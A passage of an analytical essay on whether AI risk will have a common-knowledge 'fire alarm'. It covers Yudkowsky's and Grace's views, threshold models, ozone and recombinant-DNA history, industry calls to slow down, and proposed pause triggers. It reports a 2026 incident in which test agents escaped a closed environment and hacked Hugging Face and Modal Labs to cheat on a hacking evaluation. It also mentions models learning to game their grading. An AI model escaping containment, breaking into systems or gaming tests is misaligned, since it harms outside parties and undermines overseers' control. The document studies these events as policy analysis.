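The American government has also paused this research after a much smaller shock. In October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, it stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments until December 2017. President Trump ordered another suspension in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. So warning shots can lead to a pause. But the 2014 pause was temporary, both pauses covered only government-funded research, and a five-year delay would be little use to anyone who expects AI to advance quickly.

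### The Hugging Face incident

The explainer's typical example of a warning shot is an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a very similar incident. Axios reported that AI agents the company was testing had left a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were trying to score better on a test of their hacking skills, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find the answers.

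Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face discovered and contained the intrusion by itself, and told the police days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests. OpenAI was therefore not the first to know that its models had got out. Anthropic and Meta disclosed attacks by their own models at about the same time. But ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) noted that those companies had given their models internet access, either deliberately or by mistake, and only OpenAI's had escaped from a closed test.

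Hardly anyone disputed these facts, but people drew different lessons from them. Amodei thought every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said it proved that no single company could make AI safe by working in secret, and that defenders everywhere needed broad access to AI. OpenAI said its models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". In Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Kaplan discussed what the incidents did and did not show.

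Some researchers objected to the word "rogue" because the models were working towards a goal that people had set. The objection is fair but not reassuring, because alignment researchers had been warning about systems that pursue their assigned goals by means their developers never wanted.

The incident did lead to action. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and the company paused some of its training. Within about a week of the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Altman said OpenAI had helped word it and he had talked to the White House about the need to slow down. Members of Congress introduced a regulatory framework called the FRONTIER Act and a more drastic bill to halt advanced AI until safety rules exist. By September neither had clear support, according to The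 News International's *Why AI's own builders are suddenly begging you to slow down* (2026).

Companies reacted more strongly than Soares's argument would suggest, and governments reacted about as it would suggest. The incident was not the only cause. In April Anthropic had revealed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades, which alarmed the White House. In June, as Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported, the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. The incident was also a mild warning shot in which nobody was hurt, so it is poor evidence of how governments would react to a serious one.

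The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from their staff months before the models began hacking other companies, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

### The resignations and Amodei's call

Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). He said the people building these systems sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of that at more than 10% within ten years. Within days, other employees of both companies said they supported slowing down.

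This looks like a group coming out of pluralistic ignorance, although more than 1,200 AI workers had already signed the petition in July, so they can't have been entirely unaware of each other's views. Coxon's resignation may have mattered more because someone who gives up a job is more believable than someone who only signs a letter.

On 12 September Amodei published his call for a slowdown. He told CBS that AI's exponential growth was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

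1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

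Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It planned to give the evaluators desks, access badges and laptops, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. The second step may need the US government to waive competition law, which can bar rivals from agreeing on how fast they will work.

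Other companies responded quickly and warmly. Altman promised to adopt one of the proposals, the embedded evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). A few days earlier, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) had quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

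For about a week, this came close to an alarm. The heads of competing companies had said publicly that AI was moving too fast, each knowing that the others could hear. But inspection was the only part they quickly agreed to carry out, and inspection alone doesn't slow anyone down.

Developers also have a reason to discount what rivals say about slowing down. In the pause game, a developer that intends to continue gets 3 if the others pause and 2 if they don't. A developer therefore gains by persuading the others to pause, whatever it plans to do itself, so honest and dishonest developers would both praise a slowdown. Embedded evaluators could help by letting rivals see what a company does.

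Critics also questioned the warnings themselves. Trent called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argued that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype and help the industry attract investment. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, said the industry had imposed the extinction story. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He did not want the industry to regulate itself.

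A chief executive who calls his product dangerously powerful may well be advertising it, but the marketing theory doesn't explain people who resign. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff at about the same time as Coxon, wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition" and that he wanted to hold AI companies to account. Even so, a sceptic can use the theory to answer every warning from inside the industry. In his essay, Yudkowsky expected people to argue about the evidence of danger, but he did not foresee that by 2026 many would be arguing about the motives of those who pointed to it.

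Geoffrey Irving was harder to accuse of a commercial motive, because he had been chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, after working at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%. This was a rough figure that reflected several basic disagreements about AI, which he did not expect anyone to resolve until it was too late to change course. He concluded that the time to pause was now. Yudkowsky reasoned similarly in 2017, but Irving applied the reasoning to stopping AI development and not just to doing research, and published it in a mass-market magazine.

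Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, gave a nearer date in November, when he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading.

In the same months, Messer (2026) flatly denied that humanity's death was coming, writing in the Fortune commentary *The death of humanity* that "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something". Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, instead told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. In November, Pinker (2026), who had helped run the baker and butcher experiments on common knowledge, distinguished AI safety, which he treated as a practical matter,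 from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*.

### What the public thinks

Ordinary Americans are less divided than the commentators. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown. Two-thirds disapproved of how he was handling AI.

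Most Americans already favored caution about AI in 2025, before the Hugging Face incident. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults that spring, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, surveyed 2,000 adults, and 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. The questions differ too much for the two figures to show a trend.

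People who say AI is moving "too fast" can mean many things, and some may never have heard of an agent escaping from a test. The Associated Press interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control.

These polls asked people for their own views. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) also asked 480 specialists in language technology what they thought their colleagues believed. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field, but respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. The survey also found that 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out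 nuclear war.

The survey found that AI researchers greatly overestimated their colleagues' confidence in the technology, which would discourage anyone with doubts from speaking up. But it took place a few months before ChatGPT was released. After the petitions and resignations of 2026, a researcher at a leading company could hardly think that nobody else was worried.

### How the forecasts of 2017 have done

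Yudkowsky's essay contains several forecasts besides the main one.

| Forecast in 2017 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| There will be no unmistakable sign, which everyone agrees on, before an actual AGI | Right so far |
| After each breakthrough, people will not know how many more AGI needs | Right so far |
| Heads of major AI groups will still be publishing articles against worrying about the end of the world | Wrong about the leading companies |
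| Sceptics will point out that no AI writes computer science papers or holds a sensible conversation | Wrong |
| People will find it acceptable to say AGI is ten years away only very soon before it arrives | Nobody can tell yet |
| Any general panic will be a coincidence, set off by a film and about trivial dangers | No panic, but the concern has better grounds than that |
| There may be little sign of AGI outside a secret project | Wrong so far |

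Yudkowsky's forecast about the heads of AI groups has failed most clearly. He imagined them telling the public not to let talk of extinction distract from respectable concerns, such as biased loan-approval software. Some did talk like that, including Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, who called fears of extinction preposterous. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement of the opposite view by 2023, and in September 2026 all three spoke in favour of slowing down. The people who tell the public not to worry are now mostly outside the leading companies, and they accuse the insiders of stirring up fear.

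The forecast about computer science papers has held up just as poorly. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers need to solve certain problems, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Yudkowsky had also imagined a future in which many papers showed AI meeting fundamental and frightening challenges at an increasing pace. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts look a lot like that. But he called this scenario implausibly specific and said he had made it up to be concrete, so he deserves neither much credit for anticipating the papers nor much blame for the sceptics' examples.

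His forecast about what people would find acceptable to say is harder to score. He expected that people could not respectably say AGI was perhaps ten years off until very near the end, when the signs were blatant. In 2026 respected researchers talk in public about a takeover within three years. He was right if AGI arrives in 2028, but badly wrong about how long the embarrassment would last if AGI is still decades away.

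His main forecast has held, and none of the proposed alarms has come close to disproving it. But it was also the easiest to get right, because it fails only if everyone agrees, and someone nearly always disagrees. A prediction that no sign would convince *most* of the relevant people would have been riskier. By September 2026 it would have looked doubtful, because most Americans and the heads of the companies building AI thought it was moving too fast.

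### Acceptable to worry, not agreed what to do

Yudkowsky wrote that a fire alarm would create common knowledge that "action is now due and socially acceptable". By late 2026 it was respectable to worry about AI, but there was still no common knowledge that action was due. Basu reported that a leaked draft of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while setting out a path to a value of more than two trillion dollars. Companies list even remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, but in 2017 this one would have sounded ridiculous.

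People can now do alignment research, the action Yudkowsky had in mind, without feeling foolish, and the leading companies employ people for it. The research became acceptable before AGI arrived, but too gradually for anyone to identify a single event or date that made it so. People who waited for that acceptance missed the early years, as he had warned.

Supporters of a slowdown, by contrast, agree that something is due but disagree about what. Irving wants a pause now, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Trump opposes slowing down at all. All three can cite the Hugging Face incident or the race with China without disputing the facts of either.

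The Trump administration responded to the summer's incidents with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets out four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. It includes no request that anyone slow down. Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the matter as settled.

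## The reply that concern grows by degrees, without an alarm

Worry about AI became respectable between 2017 and 2026, but no single event made it so. Grace thinks people usually come to take a danger seriously this way. She agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay and did not predict an alarm for AGI, but she thought the presence of others slows people's response to a danger without paralysing them. Unlike Yudkowsky, she also expected the evidence and the conversation about it to keep changing until AGI arrived, so each person could choose when to act.

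### How worry spreads through a group

In Grace's account, someone who notices a possible danger first mentions it casually, perhaps by asking whether anyone can smell something. Another person sniffs and agrees, sounding a little more worried, and somebody gets up to look. This continues until the group becomes concerned or drops the subject. The people who speak early risk looking foolish, but they make it easier for the next person to speak up.

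Grace gives two examples from her own life. One night at about three o'clock, her boyfriend woke up and asked her whether she could smell smoke. She could, but she had already checked the house and found that people on Twitter could smell it too, so the fire was probably large and far away. He went back to bed. Another time, she was standing in a city square with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. They joked about bombs and then changed the subject. Grace was still worried and looked for news on her phone without letting the others see. She thinks they were joking to test how concerned the group was, and that more serious answers would have made the group more concerned.

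Concern can grow faster once someone has acted on it. A person who walks out of a smoky building has staked their reputation on there being a fire. This gives those still inside more reason to believe there is one, and makes leaving less embarrassing. As more people leave, those outside begin to support each other and look down on those who stayed. A newcomer can then conform by joining the worried group.

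The drawback is that a group that rewards concern will produce plenty of it, whether or not the danger is real. Grace illustrates this with an imaginary political party, the yellows, whose members fear that there are too many frogs. A yellow who expresses terror of frogs wins applause from the other yellows. Only the greens laugh at her, and she doesn't value their opinion.

The smoke experiment is a problem for this account because most of the groups never reported the smoke. Grace guesses that people would have left sooner if they had worked in pairs and messaged each other, since it is easy to mention smoke to one person, but nobody seems to have tested this.

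### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled how one person's action can lead to another's. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will. Suppose 100 people are in a square where a riot could start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second. Those two bring in the third, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

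If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are no higher than *x*. If a share *r* has joined at one step, the share at the next step is *F*(*r*), and the process stops when *F*(*r*) equals *r*. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds are close to the average, no more than about six people join. Once their standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, nearly all 100 do. The average is the same in both cases, so one could not predict the outcome from a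 survey of how worried people are on average.

Chance can also decide the outcome. If a city's thresholds are evenly spread and crowds of 100 form at random, about half of the crowds will produce no rioters or only one, because they lack either someone who will start or someone who will follow the first.

Granovetter applied the model to strikes, new inventions and people who stay at a boring lecture because too few others have left. It also fits Grace's account, because nobody in the crowd needs common knowledge. A person with a threshold of 37 only has to see 37 people acting, whatever those people know about each other. But she does have to see them act, so a hundred people who are worried in private will not start a cascade.

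The model also shows why Grace's groups matter. Suppose a man will join once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people have joined. If he weighs everyone equally, he stays out. But if 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of whom have joined, and he gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, he perceives the share as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

AI developers deciding whether to pause are in a harder position. In the pause game, each developer gains by pausing only if all the others do, so they all have the highest possible threshold and nobody starts. A cascade would need developers with different thresholds, such as one that could tolerate stopping alone for a few months and another that would stop once a single rival had. A developer might also go first because it expected the rest to follow, but then it would need confidence in its rivals, which a cascade was supposed to make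 unnecessary.

### Hidden worry and sudden shifts

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) used a similar model to explain why revolutions surprise people. Those who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. Each person weighs the social rewards of supporting one side, which grow with that side's apparent popularity, against the discomfort of pretending to hold views they don't. In one of Kuran's examples, everyone ends up supporting the opposition if people expect more than 20% of the population to support it, and no one does if they expect less.

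Private discontent can therefore build up without anyone noticing. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled Iran, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

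Kuran's model supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that a calm group may contain many worried people. It also supports Grace's view that a modest event can bring that worry into the open, which may be why one researcher's resignation in September 2026 had such an effect. But an event can do this only if enough people are already close to changing sides. In another of Kuran's examples, opposition is so limited that no change in expectations, however large, could start a revolution.

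Under both models, concern may grow less smoothly than Grace's description implies. It can stay flat for years and then jump, or fail to jump because one person is missing. Her account is hard to test because nobody can easily observe the thresholds or hidden opinions beforehand.

### Five dangers that people took seriously

Grace listed five dangers outside AI that had caused great concern, mostly without any alarm that she knew of: damage to the ozone layer, recombinant DNA, climate change, Covid and nuclear weapons. She admitted that she knew little about some of them. The list is also biased, because it is unlikely to include a danger that nobody worried about until too late.

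Climate change has had many supposed alarms, including Californian wildfires and Greta Thunberg's speeches, but none that everyone accepted. Concern became normal on the political left but not universal. Greater concern has not brought enough action, since the world now emits over 50% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990, when the United Nations climate panel first reported. Concern about Covid came in waves, and people judged each other for both too much caution and too little.

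Hiroshima was the nearest thing to a natural alarm, because after 6 August 1945 nobody could doubt that atomic bombs worked. But even an undisputed event doesn't make it clear what people should do. Grace wasn't sure what the equivalent of evacuating would have been. If it was to surrender, Japan still hadn't done so three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki. Other governments drew different conclusions, and several built bombs of their own.

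### The ozone hole

The nearest thing to an alarm that Grace found for the ozone layer was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. It concluded that the evidence strongly supported the theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were damaging the ozone layer. People had already been worried enough to investigate, so she compared the report to someone who smells smoke, goes to look and comes back to tell friends.

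She did not discuss a better-known candidate, the ozone hole over Antarctica that three British scientists reported in May 1985. *Discovery of Antarctic ozone hole announced*, on History.com, suggests that governments acted quickly because the sudden appearance of a "hole" made a compelling story. In September 1987 the United States and about two dozen other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs.

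But governments had started earlier. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In March 1985, two months before the British paper, countries adopted the Vienna Convention, agreeing to monitor CFCs and regulate them if the science clearly required it. The convention also let the UN's environment programme open negotiations and, according to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*, made immediate action possible.

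Scientists were also still debating the cause of the hole when the treaty was adopted, according to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*, though the ozone losses provided a "vivid backdrop" to the talks. Richard Benedick (2005), who negotiated for the United States, told a Senate committee that the treaty was preventive and rested on theories about future dangers rather than proven facts.

The discovery of the hole probably still mattered a great deal. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the treaty would have come five to ten years later if the British team had not found the hole when it did. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, argues that other groups would soon have found it, with a similar effect on the talks. The two sources disagree about how much depended on one team, but both treat the discovery as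 important. It sped up an agreement that governments had already begun to prepare, which makes it more like a fire alarm than anything in Grace's account of the case.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Grace knew much more about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. She had written a history of the early controversy for MIRI, *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015).

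The concern began with very few people. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student, told a workshop about an experiment her Stanford laboratory was planning, which might have put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that live in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Paul Berg, who ran the laboratory, on 28 June to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other scientists and decided not to put the new DNA into bacteria.

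Two years later, biologists at a meeting in New Hampshire heard about a method that made it much easier to join DNA from any two organisms. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some 140 leading biologists attended and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The academy formed a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments. Some scientists disagreed, but all of them complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, in California, replaced the moratorium with safety guidelines. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for the moratorium but soon changed his mind and voted against the conference's conclusions.

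Nobody had fallen ill, and no single report had settled the matter. The 1973 meeting comes closest to an alarm, but Berg had already held back his own experiment by then, and the attendees voted only to request a study. This case supports Grace, although the vote may have helped in a way Yudkowsky would recognise, by showing everyone in the room at once how many others were worried.

The case matters for AI because competing laboratories paused, though only some kinds of experiment and only for about seven months. Grace's history lists the cooperation of funding bodies and the size of the field among the factors that seemed to matter. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, made the guidelines a condition of its grants. No comparable body pays for most of the work at the leading AI companies.

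Speaking early also brought a backlash. According to Fredrickson, five years of recriminations followed Asilomar, with hearings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg as unwilling to say whether he regretted raising the alarm about his own work. A scientist who remembers this may have a higher threshold for speaking up next time. The research also turned out to be much safer than people had feared, and by 2015 the guidelines restricted very little of it. The episode shows that experts can become concerned without an alarm, but it doesn't show that their concern will match the danger.

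### The rejoinder

A commenter on Grace's essay accepted that most dangers have no natural fire alarm, but thought this supported Yudkowsky's argument. The commenter argued that a way to create common knowledge exists only where someone has invested in it, and that people respond late without one. The examples were Covid, global warming, the Challenger space shuttle explosion and the Chernobyl nuclear disaster.

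The commenter chose these examples because they went wrong, so they have the opposite bias to Grace's. Also, not all of them show a lack of common knowledge. Engineers argued against launching Challenger the evening before it exploded, and managers overruled them. At Chernobyl, Soviet officials had hidden a serious flaw in the reactor from the operators. An alarm might have helped in either case, but so might giving the engineers a veto or telling the operators about the flaw.

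The rejoinder is stronger as a point about timing. Yudkowsky's supporters can accept that concern can grow without an alarm, as Grace showed, and still say that it grows too slowly. She gave them some support by writing that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". She also cited AI as a danger that experts took seriously without an alarm, on the grounds that the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. Another commenter objected that assigning that probability is not the same as taking the danger seriously.

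Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the essay for a newsletter, was more sympathetic to Grace. He saw much of his own work as gradually increasing caution, mainly by producing better evidence and tailoring his explanations of arguments to particular audiences. He saw building an alarm as one of many possible strategies. His position makes sense for a researcher, who can persuade people one at a time, but it doesn't answer the commenter's worry about how long persuasion takes.

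### Telling the two views apart

Grace and Yudkowsky agree on so much that the absence of an alarm doesn't show which of them is right. The order in which people act would be better evidence. If Grace is right, we should see companies and governments take precautions one after another, each encouraged by the last, even without dramatic events in between. If Yudkowsky is right, we should see private worry build up with little visible action, and new evidence should leave people about as reluctant to act as before.

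Researchers could also compare what employees of AI developers say in anonymous surveys with what they say under their own names. If the gap narrowed as the evidence grew, that would favour Grace's view over Yudkowsky's, while a gap that stayed wide would favour his. So far the record is mixed. By 2026 many insiders were openly worried, as Grace would expect, but they had not agreed on what to do.

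The commenter's claim needs a different test, comparing dangers that developed at similar speeds, some with an alarm that people had built and some without. This would be hard because a built alarm also alerts people to dangers they haven't noticed, and that alone could explain a faster response.

### Whether gradual concern is fast enough

The moratorium on recombinant DNA came three years after Pollack's phone call. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs was published in 1974. David Fahey, a scientist who advises the treaty's members, told Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn’t The Political Football* (2017) that in 1987 countries "agreed to build a brake pedal" that would only make the crash slightly slower. They later strengthened the treaty, and Benedick testified that its list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to over 90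 as evidence of damage accumulated.

Countries could start with modest action on ozone loss because it took decades, which gave them time to correct their mistakes. AI may progress too fast for that. Christiano's warning of a takeover left no more time to act than it took to get the moratorium on recombinant DNA, and Amodei's warning left less. But people were discussing AI before 2026, so some of the slow work is already done. Faster progress also produces signs more often, so people have more chances to reconsider.

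In Granovetter's crowd, the other 99 people join one at a time after the first person acts. If each took a week to notice the previous person and decide, the whole crowd would take nearly two years to act. An alarm that everyone heard and had agreed to obey could move them all at once. Grace recommended that anyone who thinks alarms are important should build them. She advised choosing measurable benchmarks before people have social reasons to resist them, and getting authorities to agree in advance on what precautions should follow.

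## Whether an agreed trigger can create common knowledge

Grace observes that people build fire alarms and teach each other what the noise means, and she therefore advises building an alarm for AI. A visitor who didn't know what a fire alarm was would have no more reason to go outside on hearing one than on hearing a power drill. If an agreement can give a siren its meaning, perhaps it can do the same for a test score or an amount of computing power. Yudkowsky's prediction would then hold only for events whose meaning nobody had agreed on beforehand.

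### How a signal gets its meaning

In his book on convention, Lewis discussed the signal that Paul Revere arranged with the sexton of a Boston church in 1775. The sexton was to hang one lantern in the steeple if the British troops set out by land and two if by water. The opposite code would have worked just as well. Because Revere's allies knew the code, they could act at once on lights that would have meant nothing to a British officer.

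This is a convention in Lewis's sense, and people would have followed a different one if they had expected the others to. They can come to share such expectations by agreeing, by remembering what everyone did last time, or by noticing that one option stands out.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied such focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had arranged nothing and could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. But they lived around New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains arrive at Grand Central, and tourists might have gone somewhere else. A focal point depends on what people have in common. American companies and Chinese ministries have less in common than Schelling's respondents did, so they would have to put more of the trigger in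 writing rather than count on the same AI result standing out to all of them.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in publicly, but there was no agreement on what such an event meant, so people drew very different lessons from it. If the leading developers had all publicly promised beforehand to stop training for a month whenever a model escaped from a closed test, each would have known on the day of the disclosure that a month's halt was due, and that the others knew it too.

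Common knowledge that the promise applies is narrower than common knowledge of danger. A developer that thought the break-in trivial and one that thought it terrifying could both see that the promise now applied. But the narrower kind is enough to establish that action is "due and socially acceptable", in Yudkowsky's words.

### What a trigger needs

A trigger can create common knowledge only if everyone can observe its condition. If the condition is a score on a developer's private test, only that developer knows when its model has reached it. Rivals may not believe the developer's report, because a developer gains when others stop.

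The agreement also has to specify what the parties will do once the trigger is met. Governments had no shared idea of what to do after Hiroshima, and companies that promise only to "take appropriate measures" would have none either. One company might stop training while another hired a few more security staff, and both could say they had kept the promise.

When the condition is met, somebody has to announce it. Otherwise each developer has to judge for itself, and as in the pause game, a fairly small chance that each rival reads the evidence differently can prevent a joint pause. An announcement replaces those separate readings with one. The parties have to recognise the announcer in advance, or a developer that dislikes the announcement will dispute the announcer's authority.

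Each party must know that the others have accepted the trigger. Suppose five companies each privately promised a regulator that they would stop if the trigger was met. When the regulator announced that it had been met, each company would know only about its own promise and could reasonably fear stopping alone. If they had all signed in front of one another, they wouldn't have that worry.

Rehearsal is less essential but still useful. In a fire drill, the wardens learn which doors stick, and everyone in the building later remembers walking out together, which is the kind of precedent Lewis had in mind. Developers could rehearse a pause by halting one training run for a day and letting inspectors confirm that it had stopped.

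### What the existing proposals specify

Several recent proposals contain some of these parts. Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment worked through one if-then commitment in detail. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, made the promises listed in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out the provisions of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which is meant for states. In September 2025 campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during a session of the United Nations General Assembly. The most recent proposal, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), is for an option to slow or pause.

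| Proposal | Condition | Action | Who decides whether the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's example | A model could guide a novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction | Secure the model, or do not release or store it | The developer at first, later with outside auditors and regulators |
| Seoul commitments | Each company sets its own | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model | The company |
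| Conditional treaty | A model above a set amount of computing poses "unacceptable risk" | States ensure that its development pauses | Government AI safety institutes |
| Global Call | Left to governments and scientists | Prohibition | Asks governments for "robust enforcement mechanisms" |
| Anthropic's option | None named | Slow or pause, if rivals verifiably do too | Nobody named |

Karnofsky defined the condition most exactly. He imagined a novice with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model would reach the tripwire, his word for the capability that sets off the commitment, if it gave such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean making and releasing the weapon. He suggested substitutes, such as having volunteers attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless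 organism. The cheapest and most common tests just ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is much easier than advising a weapon-maker, so a poor score suggests that the model is far from the tripwire, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model has reached it. He therefore recommended that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near.

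Karnofsky (2024) followed the primer in December with a piece on other possible tripwires. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation to replace them once the methods had matured. (He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president.)

The sixteen Seoul companies made their promises publicly, so each knew that the others had promised something. But each promised to obey its own trigger. A company decides which risks it would find intolerable and judges for itself whether a model has crossed its threshold. It may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details from the public. Governments at the same summit came closer to a shared trigger. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed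 to develop common risk thresholds, but the agreement did not set them.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the opposite gap. It specifies who would act and what they would do, but leaves most of the condition open. Training a model with computing above a threshold set by the institutes would trigger inspections, and a pause would follow only if the institutes judged the risk unacceptable. When Barten's group first presented the idea, a commenter on *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* called it clickbait to announce a solution and leave its crucial details for institutes to work out later.

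The complaint is fair about the headline but less damaging to the treaty. A football referee's whistle stops play even though the rules leave much to the referee's judgement, because both teams accepted the referee before the match. The treaty's harder problem is that more than one institute could be making the judgements. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may get the fullest access only to models from its own country, so the American and Chinese institutes would have to accept each other's findings.

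More than 300 prominent people, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, have signed the Global Call. They want governments to agree on red lines, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers give examples, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but do not campaign for any specific line, which probably helped them collect signatures. As a result, it is common knowledge that the signatories want limits, but not which limits they want. A ban is also not quite a trigger for a pause, because somebody still has to decide what everyone else should do after one developer breaks it.

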